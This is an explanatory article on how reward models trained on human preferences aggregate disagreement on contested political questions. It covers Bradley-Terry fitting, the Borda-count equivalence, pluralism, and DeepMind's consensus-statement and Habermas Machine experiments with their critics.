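# Training language models toward majority approval on political and moral questions

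## How reward models are used, and what makes a question contested

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, most of it from the web. After this stage it can continue text, but it does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how one such model continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush's name and then went on to executive orders, a congressional deadline and plant-breeding treaties, while a model with further training gave only two tidy sentences.

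Developers call this further training fine-tuning. In one of its main forms, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they will prefer, and the developer adjusts the first model so that it more often writes answers that the second one scores highly. RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT.

The same method also shapes what a model writes about taxes, abortion or the voting age, where the people comparing responses disagree about what is right. A developer can fit a score that predicts approval on these questions as easily as on any others, but whether that score is a sound guide to what the model should write depends on how the score is produced and what goes into it.

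Take the question "Should the voting age be lowered to 16?" and three answers, F, A and B, that a model might give.

- F argues for the change: people of 16 can work and pay tax, and they will live longest with the decisions that parliaments take now.
- A argues against it: the vote belongs with the other rights and duties of adulthood, and most people of 16 still depend on their parents.
- B sets out both cases and leaves the reader to choose.

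### From comparisons to scores, and from scores to answers

The standard method comes from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote sample answers to requests, and the researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-3 on these answers. The contractors then ranked between four and nine machine-written answers to the same request. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one. People who score or compare answers to supply training data are called raters.

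Other developers show a rater just two answers and ask for a rating on a scale, sometimes with eight steps, from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other. Lambert points out that they still reduce the rating to a choice between the two answers before training. A rater who finds F outrageous and a rater who slightly prefers A are therefore both recorded as preferring A to F. If raters never see B, their choices between F and A give no direct information about it.

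From the pairs the developer trains a reward model, which is usually a language model with a new final layer that returns a single number for a request and an answer. The number means nothing alone. What counts is the difference between two of them, and the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired contests, turns that difference into a probability. Write $r(y)$ for the score of answer $y$. The chance that a rater prefers $y$ to $z$ is then

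$$P(y \succ z) = \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(z))}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Equal scores give 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Adding ten points to every answer changes nothing. Training consists in adjusting the reward model so that these probabilities fit the choices the raters made. For each pair the developer's algorithm pushes down the quantity $-\log \sigma(r(\text{winner}) - r(\text{loser}))$, which is large whenever the loser has the higher score. If 60 of 100 raters pick F over A, and no other comparisons pull on the scores, the best fit puts F ahead by $\ln(60/40)$, or about 0.41.

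The developer now has a machine that can score any answer, including answers no rater ever read. In the reinforcement learning step the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write the goal as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\big)$$

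Here $x$ is the request, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model it started from. The first term is the average score. The second is a penalty based on how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from those of $\pi_{\text{base}}$. It keeps the model from drifting into strange text that happens to score well. A larger $\beta$ weakens the penalty.

A simpler way to use the scores is to leave the language model unchanged, have it write several answers to a request, and keep the one with the highest score. Lambert calls this best-of-N sampling. In rejection sampling, a related method, the developer typically draws 10 to 30 or more answers for each request, then fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring ones.

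Besides RLHF, developers now train models by reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. They also replace some human comparisons with comparisons made by other models, in proportions they mostly do not publish. No program can check an answer about what the voting age should be, so the training signal for such questions still has to come from human judgement or a model's imitation of it.

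### What the formula assumes when raters disagree

The score $r$ in the Bradley-Terry formula does not depend on who is judging. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states this formally as the assumption that a single function $r$ exists for which the formula holds for every request and every pair of answers. The pensioner and the sixth-former therefore share the same $r$. If they choose differently, the usual interpretation is that both were judging the same underlying quality and at least one of them misjudged it. Halpern and colleagues point out that this makes raters interchangeable and treats their conflicts as noisy observations of one common truth.

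This description is fair for many tasks. A summary either reflects the article or it doesn't, and raters do make mistakes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, mentions time pressure, a preference for longer answers and a tendency to reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists disagreement about values alongside fatigue and unclear instructions, and the formula treats them all the same way. It doesn't distinguish a tired rater who clicks on the wrong answer from a rater who believes that 16 is too young.

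Suppose 100 raters each compare F with A once, and 60 choose F. All 100 might be torn, each picking F six times in ten, or 60 might firmly support the change while 40 firmly oppose it. Both cases can produce the same data and the same fitted lead of 0.41, and adding more raters would not distinguish them. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that when raters differ in their preferences, pairwise choices alone are not enough to determine how those preferences are distributed; rankings of three or more answers are needed.

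The published figures make it hard to tell how often this matters in practice. Ouyang and colleagues found that their raters agreed about 73% of the time, and that a reward model predicted the choices of raters outside its training group with 70% accuracy, against 72% for raters inside it. So their raters had a good deal in common. However, more than half of the requests asked for brainstorming or for writing such as a story, and most comparisons had only one rater, so it is impossible to see where a second would have disagreed. The researchers acknowledge this and add that following the average preference may be undesirable where raters disagree. They also suspect that their model hedged too much partly because they had told raters to reward humility about what one knows. Such an instruction could lead raters to rank B above F and A regardless of their views on the voting age.

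Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation that often works well, and developers can use it without believing it literally. If they fit it to the judgements of divided raters, they still get a usable ranking, but that ranking is the outcome of something like an election under the Borda rule and no longer an estimate of quality. A reward model that gives each answer one score for everybody, fitted to all the raters' judgements together, is called a pooled reward model.

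### Which questions are contested

A question is contested when informed, reasonable people disagree about it because they weigh values differently, and not only because they lack facts. One test is whether the disagreement would remain if everyone agreed on every relevant fact. The dispute over the voting age would remain, because two people can accept the same figures on turnout and teenagers' political knowledge and still differ on whether the right to vote should depend on maturity or is owed to anyone who lives under the law.

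"Who is the president of the United States?" is not a contested question, because it has a known answer that anyone can check. Approval of an answer is at best a stand-in for its correctness. "Would a lower voting age raise turnout over the next twenty years?" is harder to classify. Researchers might reasonably disagree about it today, but they would be disagreeing about evidence, and more evidence should reduce the disagreement. A poll of raters on that question measures what they believe about turnout.

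The test alone does not distinguish contested questions from matters of taste. Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and printed the results side by side. Readers will disagree about which is better, and no fact will settle it, but each can keep the poem they like without affecting the others. People who disagree about the voting age, by contrast, offer reasons they expect the other side to accept, and the dispute ends in a law that also binds the losers.

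Real questions often mix disputes about facts with judgements about values. For *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues asked people in Britain whether to lower the speed limit on roads. One participant wrote that slower driving would reduce deaths and pollution and barely lengthen journeys. Another thought that lowering the higher limits would not have much impact. This is a dispute about facts, but even if a study settled it, people would still have to decide how much travelling time saving a given number of lives is worth. An answer to the speed-limit question can therefore contain both a factual error, which remains an error however many people approve of it, and a judgement that no study could confirm.

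Researchers do not always keep these kinds of question apart. The *PERSPECTRA* dataset (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) covers 100 "controversial" topics, including whether Marvel's fictional universe is better than DC's and whether everyone in the United States should have a right to basic healthcare. Mixing them does little harm in testing whether models can tell viewpoints apart, which is the dataset's purpose. It would do more harm in deciding how to train a model, because picking a side on healthcare affects users quite differently from picking a side on comic books.

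*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) draws a related distinction between correct and reasonable answers. An answer is correct if someone can verify it conclusively, or if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant swaths of the population would agree. The second category covers answers to unsettled empirical questions as well as contested ones, and a popular falsehood could qualify just because many people believe it, although the paper allows developers to impose further restrictions. The definition of a contested question includes the word "informed" to exclude such falsehoods. But somebody then has to decide who counts as informed and reasonable, and people who disagree about the voting age may disagree about that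 as well.

### A statement for a group and a default for everyone

Training for approval serves two purposes that are easy to confuse. Bakker and colleagues, mostly at the AI company DeepMind, had each member of a small group write down an opinion, and a language model drafted 16 candidate statements from those opinions. A reward model then predicted how much each member would agree with each draft, based on what that member had written, and the researchers picked the draft with the best predicted result for the group. This kind of reward model is opinion-conditioned, meaning it gives each draft a separate score for each person. The people who read the statement were the same people whose opinions had gone into it, and the researchers stress that they did not train the model to hold any opinion of its own.

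An assistant such as ChatGPT, by contrast, needs a default way of answering anyone who asks about the voting age, usually without a statement of that person's views. Its readers are a different and far larger group than its raters. Bakker and colleagues describe this as fitting a model to a single "generic" user.

Success at writing statements that a small group accepts is weak evidence of success at answering the public. Five people who split three to two on the voting age might all accept "try it in local elections first, then review". They know the sentence is a compromise, can see their own views in it, and can reject it. If an assistant gives the same sentence to everyone who asks about the voting age, it becomes advocacy for a particular policy, addressed to people who had no part in the compromise.

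Some cases fall in between, such as a company or public body that may want a standing default that follows its own policy. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) studies decisions in such organisations and warns that training on aggregated preferences may build in one consensus set of values even though institutions differ.

### Three kinds of pluralism

If one default cannot suit everybody, a developer might want a model that reflects the disagreement. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways to do this. The first is named after the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time.

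| Kind | What the model does | What it returns on the voting age |
|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | Gives the range of reasonable views within one answer | B, with any further reasonable view added, such as votes at 16 in local elections only |
| Steerable pluralism | Answers from a particular perspective when a user asks for it or is known to hold it | F for a user who wants the case in favour, A for a user who wants the case against |
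| Distributional pluralism | Gives different answers over many runs, in the proportions in which a population holds them | F in about 40 runs out of 100 and A in about 60, if 40% of the population favour the change and 60% oppose it |

Each type of pluralism requires the developer to make a choice. For Overton pluralism, the developer must decide which views count as reasonable, and a poor decision produces false balance. For steerable pluralism, the developer must decide which perspectives users can choose, and a perspective defined too broadly becomes a stereotype. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) also places personalisation in this category, since it steers a model towards one user's values. For distributional pluralism, the developer must choose a population for the model to copy, which is reasonable for a model that simulates a survey but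 much less obviously so for a general assistant. Distributional pluralism also reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity.

A pooled reward model suits some of the three kinds of pluralism better than others. It can allow steerable pluralism because the score depends on the request as well as the answer. When a user asks for the case in favour, even raters who oppose the change may prefer F because it does what the user asked. Overton pluralism can emerge without being a training goal if raters like answers such as B. Sorensen and colleagues think this is possible but want it studied, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a model for it deliberately. Distributional pluralism fits worst. Once F has a lead of 0.41 over A, the reinforcement learning step favours F on every run, including the runs in which a model that matched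 the population's spread of views would have answered A. In the objective given above, only the penalty for moving away from the starting model helps A keep its share.

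## Statements written to win a group's agreement

Bakker and colleagues built a reward model that scores each draft statement separately for each person, based on that person's opinion. A group of five therefore has five scores per statement, and the researchers had to choose explicitly how to combine them into one decision. Fitting a single reward model to everyone's pooled judgments also combines their preferences, but leaves that choice implicit.

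### Writing and scoring the drafts

The researchers wrote 152 questions about British public affairs, such as whether to ban short-haul flights within the UK. They then had Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), write more in the same style until they had 3,500. They removed questions they thought likely to draw extremist or discriminatory answers, which left 2,922. They held back 302 of these, on topics that didn't appear in training, for a separate test.

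The study divided 3,211 people in the UK into 746 groups, mostly of four or five. Each participant first rated a claim, such as "The government should increase taxes on the rich", on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and then wrote a short opinion. Chinchilla received the question and the opinions and drafted statements on the group's behalf. Participants rated their agreement with each draft they saw and, separately, its quality.

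The researchers fine-tuned the drafting model on drafts with high quality ratings, whether or not the group agreed with them, so that it would keep producing a variety of positions. They used the agreement ratings to train the reward model on pairs of drafts. If someone gave one draft a 6 and another a 3, the reward model learned to score the first higher for a person with the same opinion. The researchers dropped pairs whose ratings differed by only one point, ran the whole cycle twice and ended with 10,434 pairs.

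The finished system uses best-of-N sampling, not reinforcement learning. It chooses among 16 drafts using a formula that combines the group members' scores, instead of the single score that best-of-N sampling usually uses.

### Turning five scores into one choice

Economists call a rule that combines individual scores into a score for the group a social welfare function. Bakker and colleagues took theirs from a family with one adjustable setting, $\alpha$, which measures aversion to inequality. If $u_i$ is the predicted agreement of member $i$ in a group of $n$, the welfare of a draft is

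$$W_\alpha = \left(\frac{u_1^{p} + u_2^{p} + \cdots + u_n^{p}}{n}\right)^{1/p} \text{ with } p = 1-\alpha \quad (\alpha \ge 0,\ \alpha \ne 1), \qquad W_1 = (u_1 u_2 \cdots u_n)^{1/n}$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the formula gives the plain average, the utilitarian case. At $\alpha = 1$ it multiplies the scores and takes the $n$th root, the Nash case, in which one very low score sharply lowers the result. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, only the lowest score counts. This case is called Rawlsian after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for the arrangement that is best for whoever is worst off.

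Suppose four members of a group want to lower the voting age to 16 and one opposes it. The reward model predicts their ratings of three drafts on the seven-point scale.

| Draft | Each of four supporters | One opponent | Utilitarian | Nash | Rawlsian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Lower the voting age to 16." | 7 | 1 | **5.8** | 4.7 | 1 |
| "Try it in local elections first, then review." | 6 | 3 | 5.4 | **5.2** | 3 |
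| "The voting age matters and deserves careful thought." | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | **4** |

Each setting picks a different draft. The Rawlsian setting protects the dissenter here by choosing a draft to which everyone is indifferent. Whether more concern for the dissenter produces a better compromise depends on which drafts the drafting model has written.

The formula also requires that one person's 4 mean the same as another's, which Bakker and colleagues say they assume for simplicity. Their training data cannot guarantee this, because the reward model learns only which of two drafts a given person prefers. Its scores would fit those choices equally well if all of the opponent's were three points higher. The utilitarian winner would stay the same, since every draft would gain equally, but the Rawlsian winner would switch from the third draft to the second.

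### What the groups thought of the statements

On familiar kinds of questions, participants preferred their favourite of three machine-written statements to their favourite of the other members' opinions 65% of the time, compared with 59.5% on the held-back topics. Both results are weaker evidence about human ability than they seem, because the opinion writers were stating their own views and had no reason to look for a compromise.

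Unanimity is a stricter measure. Bakker and colleagues called a round divisive if the members did not all take the same side on the claim under discussion, and about half of the rounds were divisive. In 40.8% of these, the system produced a statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with. The same fine-tuned drafting model did so in 31.9% without the selection step, and Chinchilla did so in 33.8% with only instructions. The full method therefore added about seven percentage points to what instructions alone achieved.

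One printed example concerns a ban on smoking at home. Three of the four participants opposed a ban, and the fourth wanted smoking banned everywhere. The selected statement endorsed a ban in public places but rejected one in the home. Two of the opponents strongly agreed with it, the third somewhat agreed, and the supporter of a ban somewhat disagreed.

The researchers also checked whether the system was responding to the particular group or just writing agreeable prose. For some statements, they silently left out one or two of the five opinions. The people whose opinions were left out agreed with the result less than the others did, by 0.47 points on the seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73), but rated its quality almost the same. The gap is modest, but it shows that the content of the statements depended on whose opinions the system received, and that readers could notice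 the difference even when they thought the writing equally good.

The choice of welfare function mattered much less than the table above suggests. In a further experiment, the researchers selected statements under the utilitarian, Nash and Rawlsian settings and had groups rate them all. None of the three reliably did best by its own standard. The only statistically significant difference was the reverse of what was expected, because the utilitarian choice scored higher than the Rawlsian one on the agreement of the least satisfied member, which the Rawlsian setting is meant to maximize. Bakker and colleagues suspect that their utilitarian setting already raised the lowest scores so much that the others had little room to differ. The 16 drafts may also have been too similar, or the predictions too rough, for the setting to have any effect. The experiment gives no evidence that a Rawlsian setting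 protects dissenters, so researchers who train general models to benefit the worst-served group need separate evidence that their approach works.

### The Habermas Machine

Most of the same team built a successor, the Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher of public reasoning. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. The system still drafts 16 statements and predicts each member's reaction, but it differs in how it selects a statement and in what happens next.

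For selection, the researchers replaced the welfare function with a simulated election. They turned each member's predicted scores into a ranking of the drafts and combined the rankings by the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares drafts two at a time. If more than half of the members prefer one draft to each of its rivals, the method selects that draft. Sometimes no draft meets this condition, because draft A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The method then rates chains of victories by their narrowest win. It selects a draft if its strongest chain to every rival is at least as strong as the rival's strongest chain back. Near-identical drafts do not split the vote under this rule, which is useful when one model has written all 16.

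*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a later essay from the same circle of researchers, explains the change. Rankings don't require assuming that one person's strength of feeling can be compared with another's, and participants gain less by exaggerating. But rankings discard information about how strongly people feel. In the voting-age example, four members rank "Lower the voting age to 16" first, so it beats each of the other drafts by four votes to one and wins. The opponent's rating of 1 counts for no more than a 3 would have. The election is fair in the sense that every vote has equal weight, but any protection for the minority has to come from another part of the process.

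Some of it comes from the critiques. A discussion of one question lasts about 15 minutes:

1. Each member privately writes an opinion, on average 65 words long.
2. The Habermas Machine runs its simulated election several times and returns several statements, which the members rate and rank.
3. The members see the winner of that real vote and privately write what is wrong with it.
4. The Habermas Machine drafts revised statements from the opinions, the first winner and the critiques, and the members vote again.
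5. The members choose between the first winner and the revised one.

Participants chose the revised statement between 64% and 68% of the time. People might favour whatever they see last, or whatever they have worked on, so the researchers ran a separate experiment in which some of the new statements took account of the critiques and others did not. Groups ranked the statements that took account of the critiques higher, even after the researchers adjusted for length.

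To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator, with some training and a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. This comparison is fairer than the earlier one against individual opinions, since the mediators were trying to write something the group would accept. However, the mediators were amateurs, and neither side had a critique round. The machine's statements were longer (126 words against 105), but participants agreed with them more even after an adjustment for length.

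A panel of 155 outside judges found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. They saw no reliable difference in whether a statement summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. Tessler and colleagues' summary lists "perceived fairness" among the machine's advantages, but the detailed results support a narrower claim, that judges were less likely to think the statement expressed its writer's own opinion.

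### Whose views moved, and whose weight grew

The participants rated the flat claim again after the discussions. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap in percentage points between the two sides. A group split four to one scores 60, and a unanimous group scores 100. The average rose by about eight points in three sets of groups. One person switching to the larger side in a group of five adds 40 points, so the average rise equals one such switch in every five discussions. In the first set, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

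In another 75 groups, members read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and their agreement did not change. This suggests that a common statement increases agreement more than exchanging opinions alone. The statement may not have to be written by a machine, since in an exploratory analysis the researchers found a similar convergence in the rounds that the human mediators won.

Opinion shifted towards the majority more often than towards the minority, with the larger side growing in 29% to 32% of discussions and the smaller side in 20% to 26%. The group statements, however, moved towards the minority after the critiques. To measure this, the researchers used a program that turns text into a list of numbers, and placed every opinion and group statement on a line from a plain "no" to a plain "yes" on each question. They then calculated which mixture of the majority's and the minority's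 positions best reproduced the group statement. The minority made up 29% of the members on average, and its position had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 after the critiques.

Tessler and colleagues conclude that the system avoids a tyranny of the majority. The results do show that critiques from the losing side changed the text, which could not have happened in a one-off vote. But a weight of 0.36 only locates a statement between two poles, and a minority may still reject a text that has moved some way towards its view. The measure is also rough, since the positions it assigned to individual opinions accounted for 41% of the variation in their writers' ratings of the claim.

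The team repeated the exercise with 200 people selected to match the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, region and social position. The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that organises citizens' assemblies, chose the participants. Endorsement was about as high as before, and agreement rose again. The groups' views tended to move in the same direction on five of nine questions. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements had caused these shifts, although a test on about 125 group discussions could have missed a modest effect. The assembly heard from no experts, and nobody checked the participants' facts.

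No outside team appears to have repeated these experiments with human participants by October 2026. The closest to an independent test is *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025), which uses scenarios from the published data to compare the Habermas Machine's original statements with those of several other methods. It scores each statement by how improbable the text is according to a language model representing the least satisfied participant. This makes it possible to compare algorithms without recruiting people to rate the statements, but without human ratings it cannot confirm or overturn the finding that groups prefer the machine's statements. *Habermolt* (2026) builds on the machine's design by having AI representatives write and rank statements on people's behalf. This makes taking part easier, but the result then also depends on how well the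 representatives predict people's views.

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that the Habermas Machine infers what people would prefer instead of asking them. The group's members vote only on the few statements that remain after a simulated election based on these predictions. If the reward model predicts preferences less accurately for some people, such as those who write in non-standard English, their simulated votes will be wrong more often, and counting all votes equally will not correct this. The essay *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* acknowledges the problem and suggests showing participants their predicted rankings so that they can correct them.

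### Is agreement the right target?

The most common objection is that the machine produces agreement without deliberation. In deliberative democracy, the theory that the system's name invokes, decisions are legitimate because free and equal citizens have argued about them in public. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, points out that participants never address one another. By his count they act four times, twice to write and twice to evaluate, always in private. The system takes their preferences as given and looks for the text that best satisfies them, whereas deliberation should help people work out what their preferences ought to be. He adds that Habermas never made consensus the goal. For Habermas, people must be ready to reach agreement in order to argue honestly, but they may well finish without agreeing. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026)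 reports the same objection from another critic, Volpe.

In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, technology ethics researcher Henrik Skaug Sætra similarly criticizes Tessler and colleagues for measuring endorsement but not whether participants came to trust or respect those who disagreed with them. A group might find wording that everyone can accept without reducing the underlying conflict.

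The researchers have answered parts of this. Tessler and colleagues say that a group statement need not express a single view, and that members may endorse it as a fair record of where they still differ. The later essay defines common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, even if they don't believe it. It gives "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y" as a possible form for a statement, and presents the statements as proposals that people can reject. Working in private spares participants social pressure, and in surveys they often reported learning about other viewpoints. The essay concedes that written exchanges through a machine may build little trust or empathy, and leaves open whether an agreement can last without them.

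Palomo Hernández goes too far when he writes that the design rules out ending without agreement, since members can and do reject the statements they are shown. He also describes preferences as fixed, but some participants changed their minds. He and Sætra are right that the process lacks an exchange of reasons, and the surveys do not answer this criticism, because people can learn that others think differently without having to respond to them. The system is best judged as a drafting tool that a citizens' assembly might use between debates.

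### Vague wording, good prose and the missing dissenter

A statement can also win approval by committing nobody to anything. *Agora* (2026), which describes a tool for teaching people to find consensus, warns in its scoring guide that "the wage should be fair" may attract high support and still be a poor statement. Everyone can agree with it because each reader has their own idea of a fair wage. Under a rule that counts only agreement, a statement scores no higher for settling something.

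The evidence for groups of five is fairly reassuring, since the outside judges found the machine's statements more informative than the human ones. But the judges rated clarity and content, and did not test whether two members who endorsed the same sentence would draw the same conclusion from it about policy. Larger groups are a bigger worry. The essay on AI mediation warns that seeking endorsement from very many people could lead to "short, bland statements that say little of substance". It proposes dividing 1,000 residents among 100 virtual tables of ten. Each table agrees on a statement, and the system then looks for agreement among the tables, ten at a time, and finally among the resulting clusters. This staged process would be easier to check, but it could remove a widespread minority early, because a view held by two people at every table might be missing from all 100 statements.

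The effect of good writing is harder to separate from the effect of content. Bakker and colleagues admit that they do not know exactly why people liked their statements, which also received more ratings of "excellent quality" than those of rival methods. In the test with omitted opinions, people whose opinions were left out agreed less with the statements but rated the prose just as highly. Good prose therefore does not fully explain the approval, though it may explain some of it. The researchers also warn that participants who write with confidence or authority may have more influence on the result.

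Bakker and colleagues also warn that others might present a group's statement as unanimous, or use it to justify action that the group never supported. The wording can make this easier. When one group discussed whether the government should subsidise house prices, four members were in favour to some degree and one was firmly against. The selected statement began "We believe" and then repeated one supporter's opinion almost word for word, including a first-person singular remark about handouts to the idle. It did not mention the member who thought the government should stay out of the housing market, so a reader who saw only the statement could not tell that anyone disagreed. Publishing the votes beside the statement would reveal the disagreement and would take almost no effort.

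Sætra also warns that if people regard the machine's statements as neutral, they may examine them less closely than they would a human mediator's. Palomo Hernández looks at who set the agenda. The researchers wrote a list of questions, used a language model to extend it, and then deleted the questions they considered too risky. He grants that a group could bring its own questions to the same tool. *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation* (Oleart and Palomo Hernández, 2025) extends the criticism to the wider hope that technology will repair democratic institutions.

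### A general assistant without a group

A general assistant usually isn't given anyone's opinion, so an opinion-conditioned reward model has no input, and there is no round of critiques. Tests that removed parts of the Habermas Machine showed that the simulated election contributed most to high endorsement, but a general assistant usually has no group of voters to simulate.

A developer could collect a few hundred written opinions on the voting age from a representative sample, have the reward model predict how much each writer would agree with each of several possible answers, and adopt the answer that does best under a chosen rule. The results on held-back topics suggest that such predictions can carry over to questions the reward model was not trained on. It is unknown whether they also carry over to other countries, since every participant lived in the UK. The developer would also have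 to decide whose opinions to include. Most users' opinions would be left out, just as Bakker and colleagues silently left out those of some participants.

The form of the answer would also have to change, because an assistant has no "we" to speak for. A list of where people agree and differ would still make sense, even for a user who doesn't belong to a group. Answer B is close to such a list.

The separate scores carry over best. A developer who keeps one prediction for each viewpoint can see who would object to an answer, try several values of $\alpha$ and defend the one they pick. A reward model trained on the pooled ratings of the five people in the voting-age example would return a single number for each draft, so the developer could not recover the opponent's rating of 1 by changing $\alpha$ later.

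## The voting rule inside a pooled reward model

When a developer fits a pooled reward model, the fitting procedure settles conflicts between raters. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting and other collective decisions, calls such a procedure an aggregation rule because it turns many people's judgements into one ranking or choice. Different aggregation rules can pick different winners from the same votes, so it matters which one the developer uses.

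Under idealised conditions, a pooled reward model ranks answers by the voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in 18th-century France. Each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns one point for every rival ranked below it on each ballot. Dividing a candidate's points by the number of voters times the number of rivals gives its Borda score. With raters as voters and answers as candidates, an answer's Borda score is the share of raters who prefer it to a rival, averaged over all rivals. If 60% of raters prefer an answer to one rival and 80% prefer it to the only other, its Borda score is 70%.

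### Why the fit amounts to a Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell analysed what happens when something affects raters' choices that the reward model cannot see. They call this hidden context, and one example is which rater made the choice. Suppose that the fit may give each answer any score at all, that the supply of comparisons is unlimited, and that every pair comes up equally often. The fitted Bradley-Terry scores then satisfy

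$$r(y) > r(z) \iff \text{Borda}(y) > \text{Borda}(z)$$

The proof rests on what happens when training stops. Training raises an answer's score as long as the answer wins more often in the data than the formula predicts, and lowers it in the opposite case. At the best fit the two agree for every answer:

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \text{average over rivals } z \text{ of } \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big)$$

The left side is how often $y$ beats a random rival, and the right side is how often its score predicts it will. If we count an answer's comparison with itself as a tie, which changes no ranking, then win rate is the same increasing function of score for every answer. An answer with a higher win rate therefore has a higher score.

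Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) and *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) both reproduce the proof for RLHF. The second paper warns that the result may fail if some pairs are compared more often than others.

### The same raters, different winners

Suppose 100 raters judge the three answers on the voting age. Fifty-five rank them F, B, A because they want the case for votes at 16 or, failing that, a balanced answer. The other 45 rank them B, A, F.

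| Answer | Raters who prefer it to F | to B | to A | Borda score | Majority contests won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F (for) | – | 55 | 55 | 55 | 2 |
| B (balanced) | 45 | – | 100 | **72.5** | 1 |
| A (against) | 45 | 0 | – | 22.5 | 0 |

F is the majority winner because more than half of the raters prefer it to each rival head-to-head, but the reward model ranks B first. Solving the equation above gives B a lead of 0.53 over F, and F a lead of 0.99 over A. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 0.53 predicts that 63% of raters prefer B to F, but only 45% do. The equation requires the fit to match only the averages, which it does, even though its predictions for all three pairs are wrong.

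B leads F because all 55 F supporters prefer B to A, though they care little about that choice and would rather see neither answer. Without A among the candidates, F would win by 55 to 45.

The number of drafts of each kind also matters. Halpern and colleagues state the theorem for a developer who draws both answers in a pair from one pool of drafts, so each rival counts in proportion to how often it appears in the pool. Suppose A makes up some share of the pool, and F and B split the rest equally. With the raters' opinions unchanged, B leads if A makes up more than a tenth of the drafts, and F leads if A makes up less.

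According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers reduce the judgements on each pair to the majority's choice and discard the rest as noise. Every share in the table then becomes 100 or 0, and an answer's Borda score is the proportion of its rivals that it beats by majority vote. Ranking answers by this score is equivalent to Copeland's rule, which counts the majority contests each candidate wins. F now comes first, so the majority's view replaces the balanced answer. Reducing judgements to a majority choice requires several raters per pair, however. Ouyang and colleagues mostly had one, so their procedure was closer to Borda's rule than to Copeland's.

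Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences under Borda's rule. If 36 of the 55 F supporters pretend to prefer A to B, B's score drops to 54.5 and F wins with 55. Each of the 36 would only have to choose A whenever that pair came up, without coordinating at the time.

### Polarised raters and reworded answers

Suppose 55 raters rank the answers F, B, A, and 45 rank them A, B, F. The Borda scores are 55 for F, 50 for B and 45 for A, so the majority's answer wins. In such a split, a balanced answer that everyone ranks second always scores 50, so it loses to the larger camp's answer even if the camps are 51 and 49. B won the earlier example because nearly half of the raters liked it best.

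Suppose the language model then writes a clumsy rewording of A, which every rater places just below A and above whatever came after A.

| Answer | Before the copy | With a copy that everyone likes less than A | With a copy that raters cannot tell from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | **55** | 55 | **55** |
| B | 50 | 51.7 | 51.7 |
| A | 45 | **63.3** | 46.7 |
| Copy of A | – | 30 | 46.7 |

A goes from last place to first because it now has a rival that it beats 100 to 0, although no rater has changed their mind about the voting age. If the raters are indifferent between the two versions and split evenly, A gains too little to overtake F.

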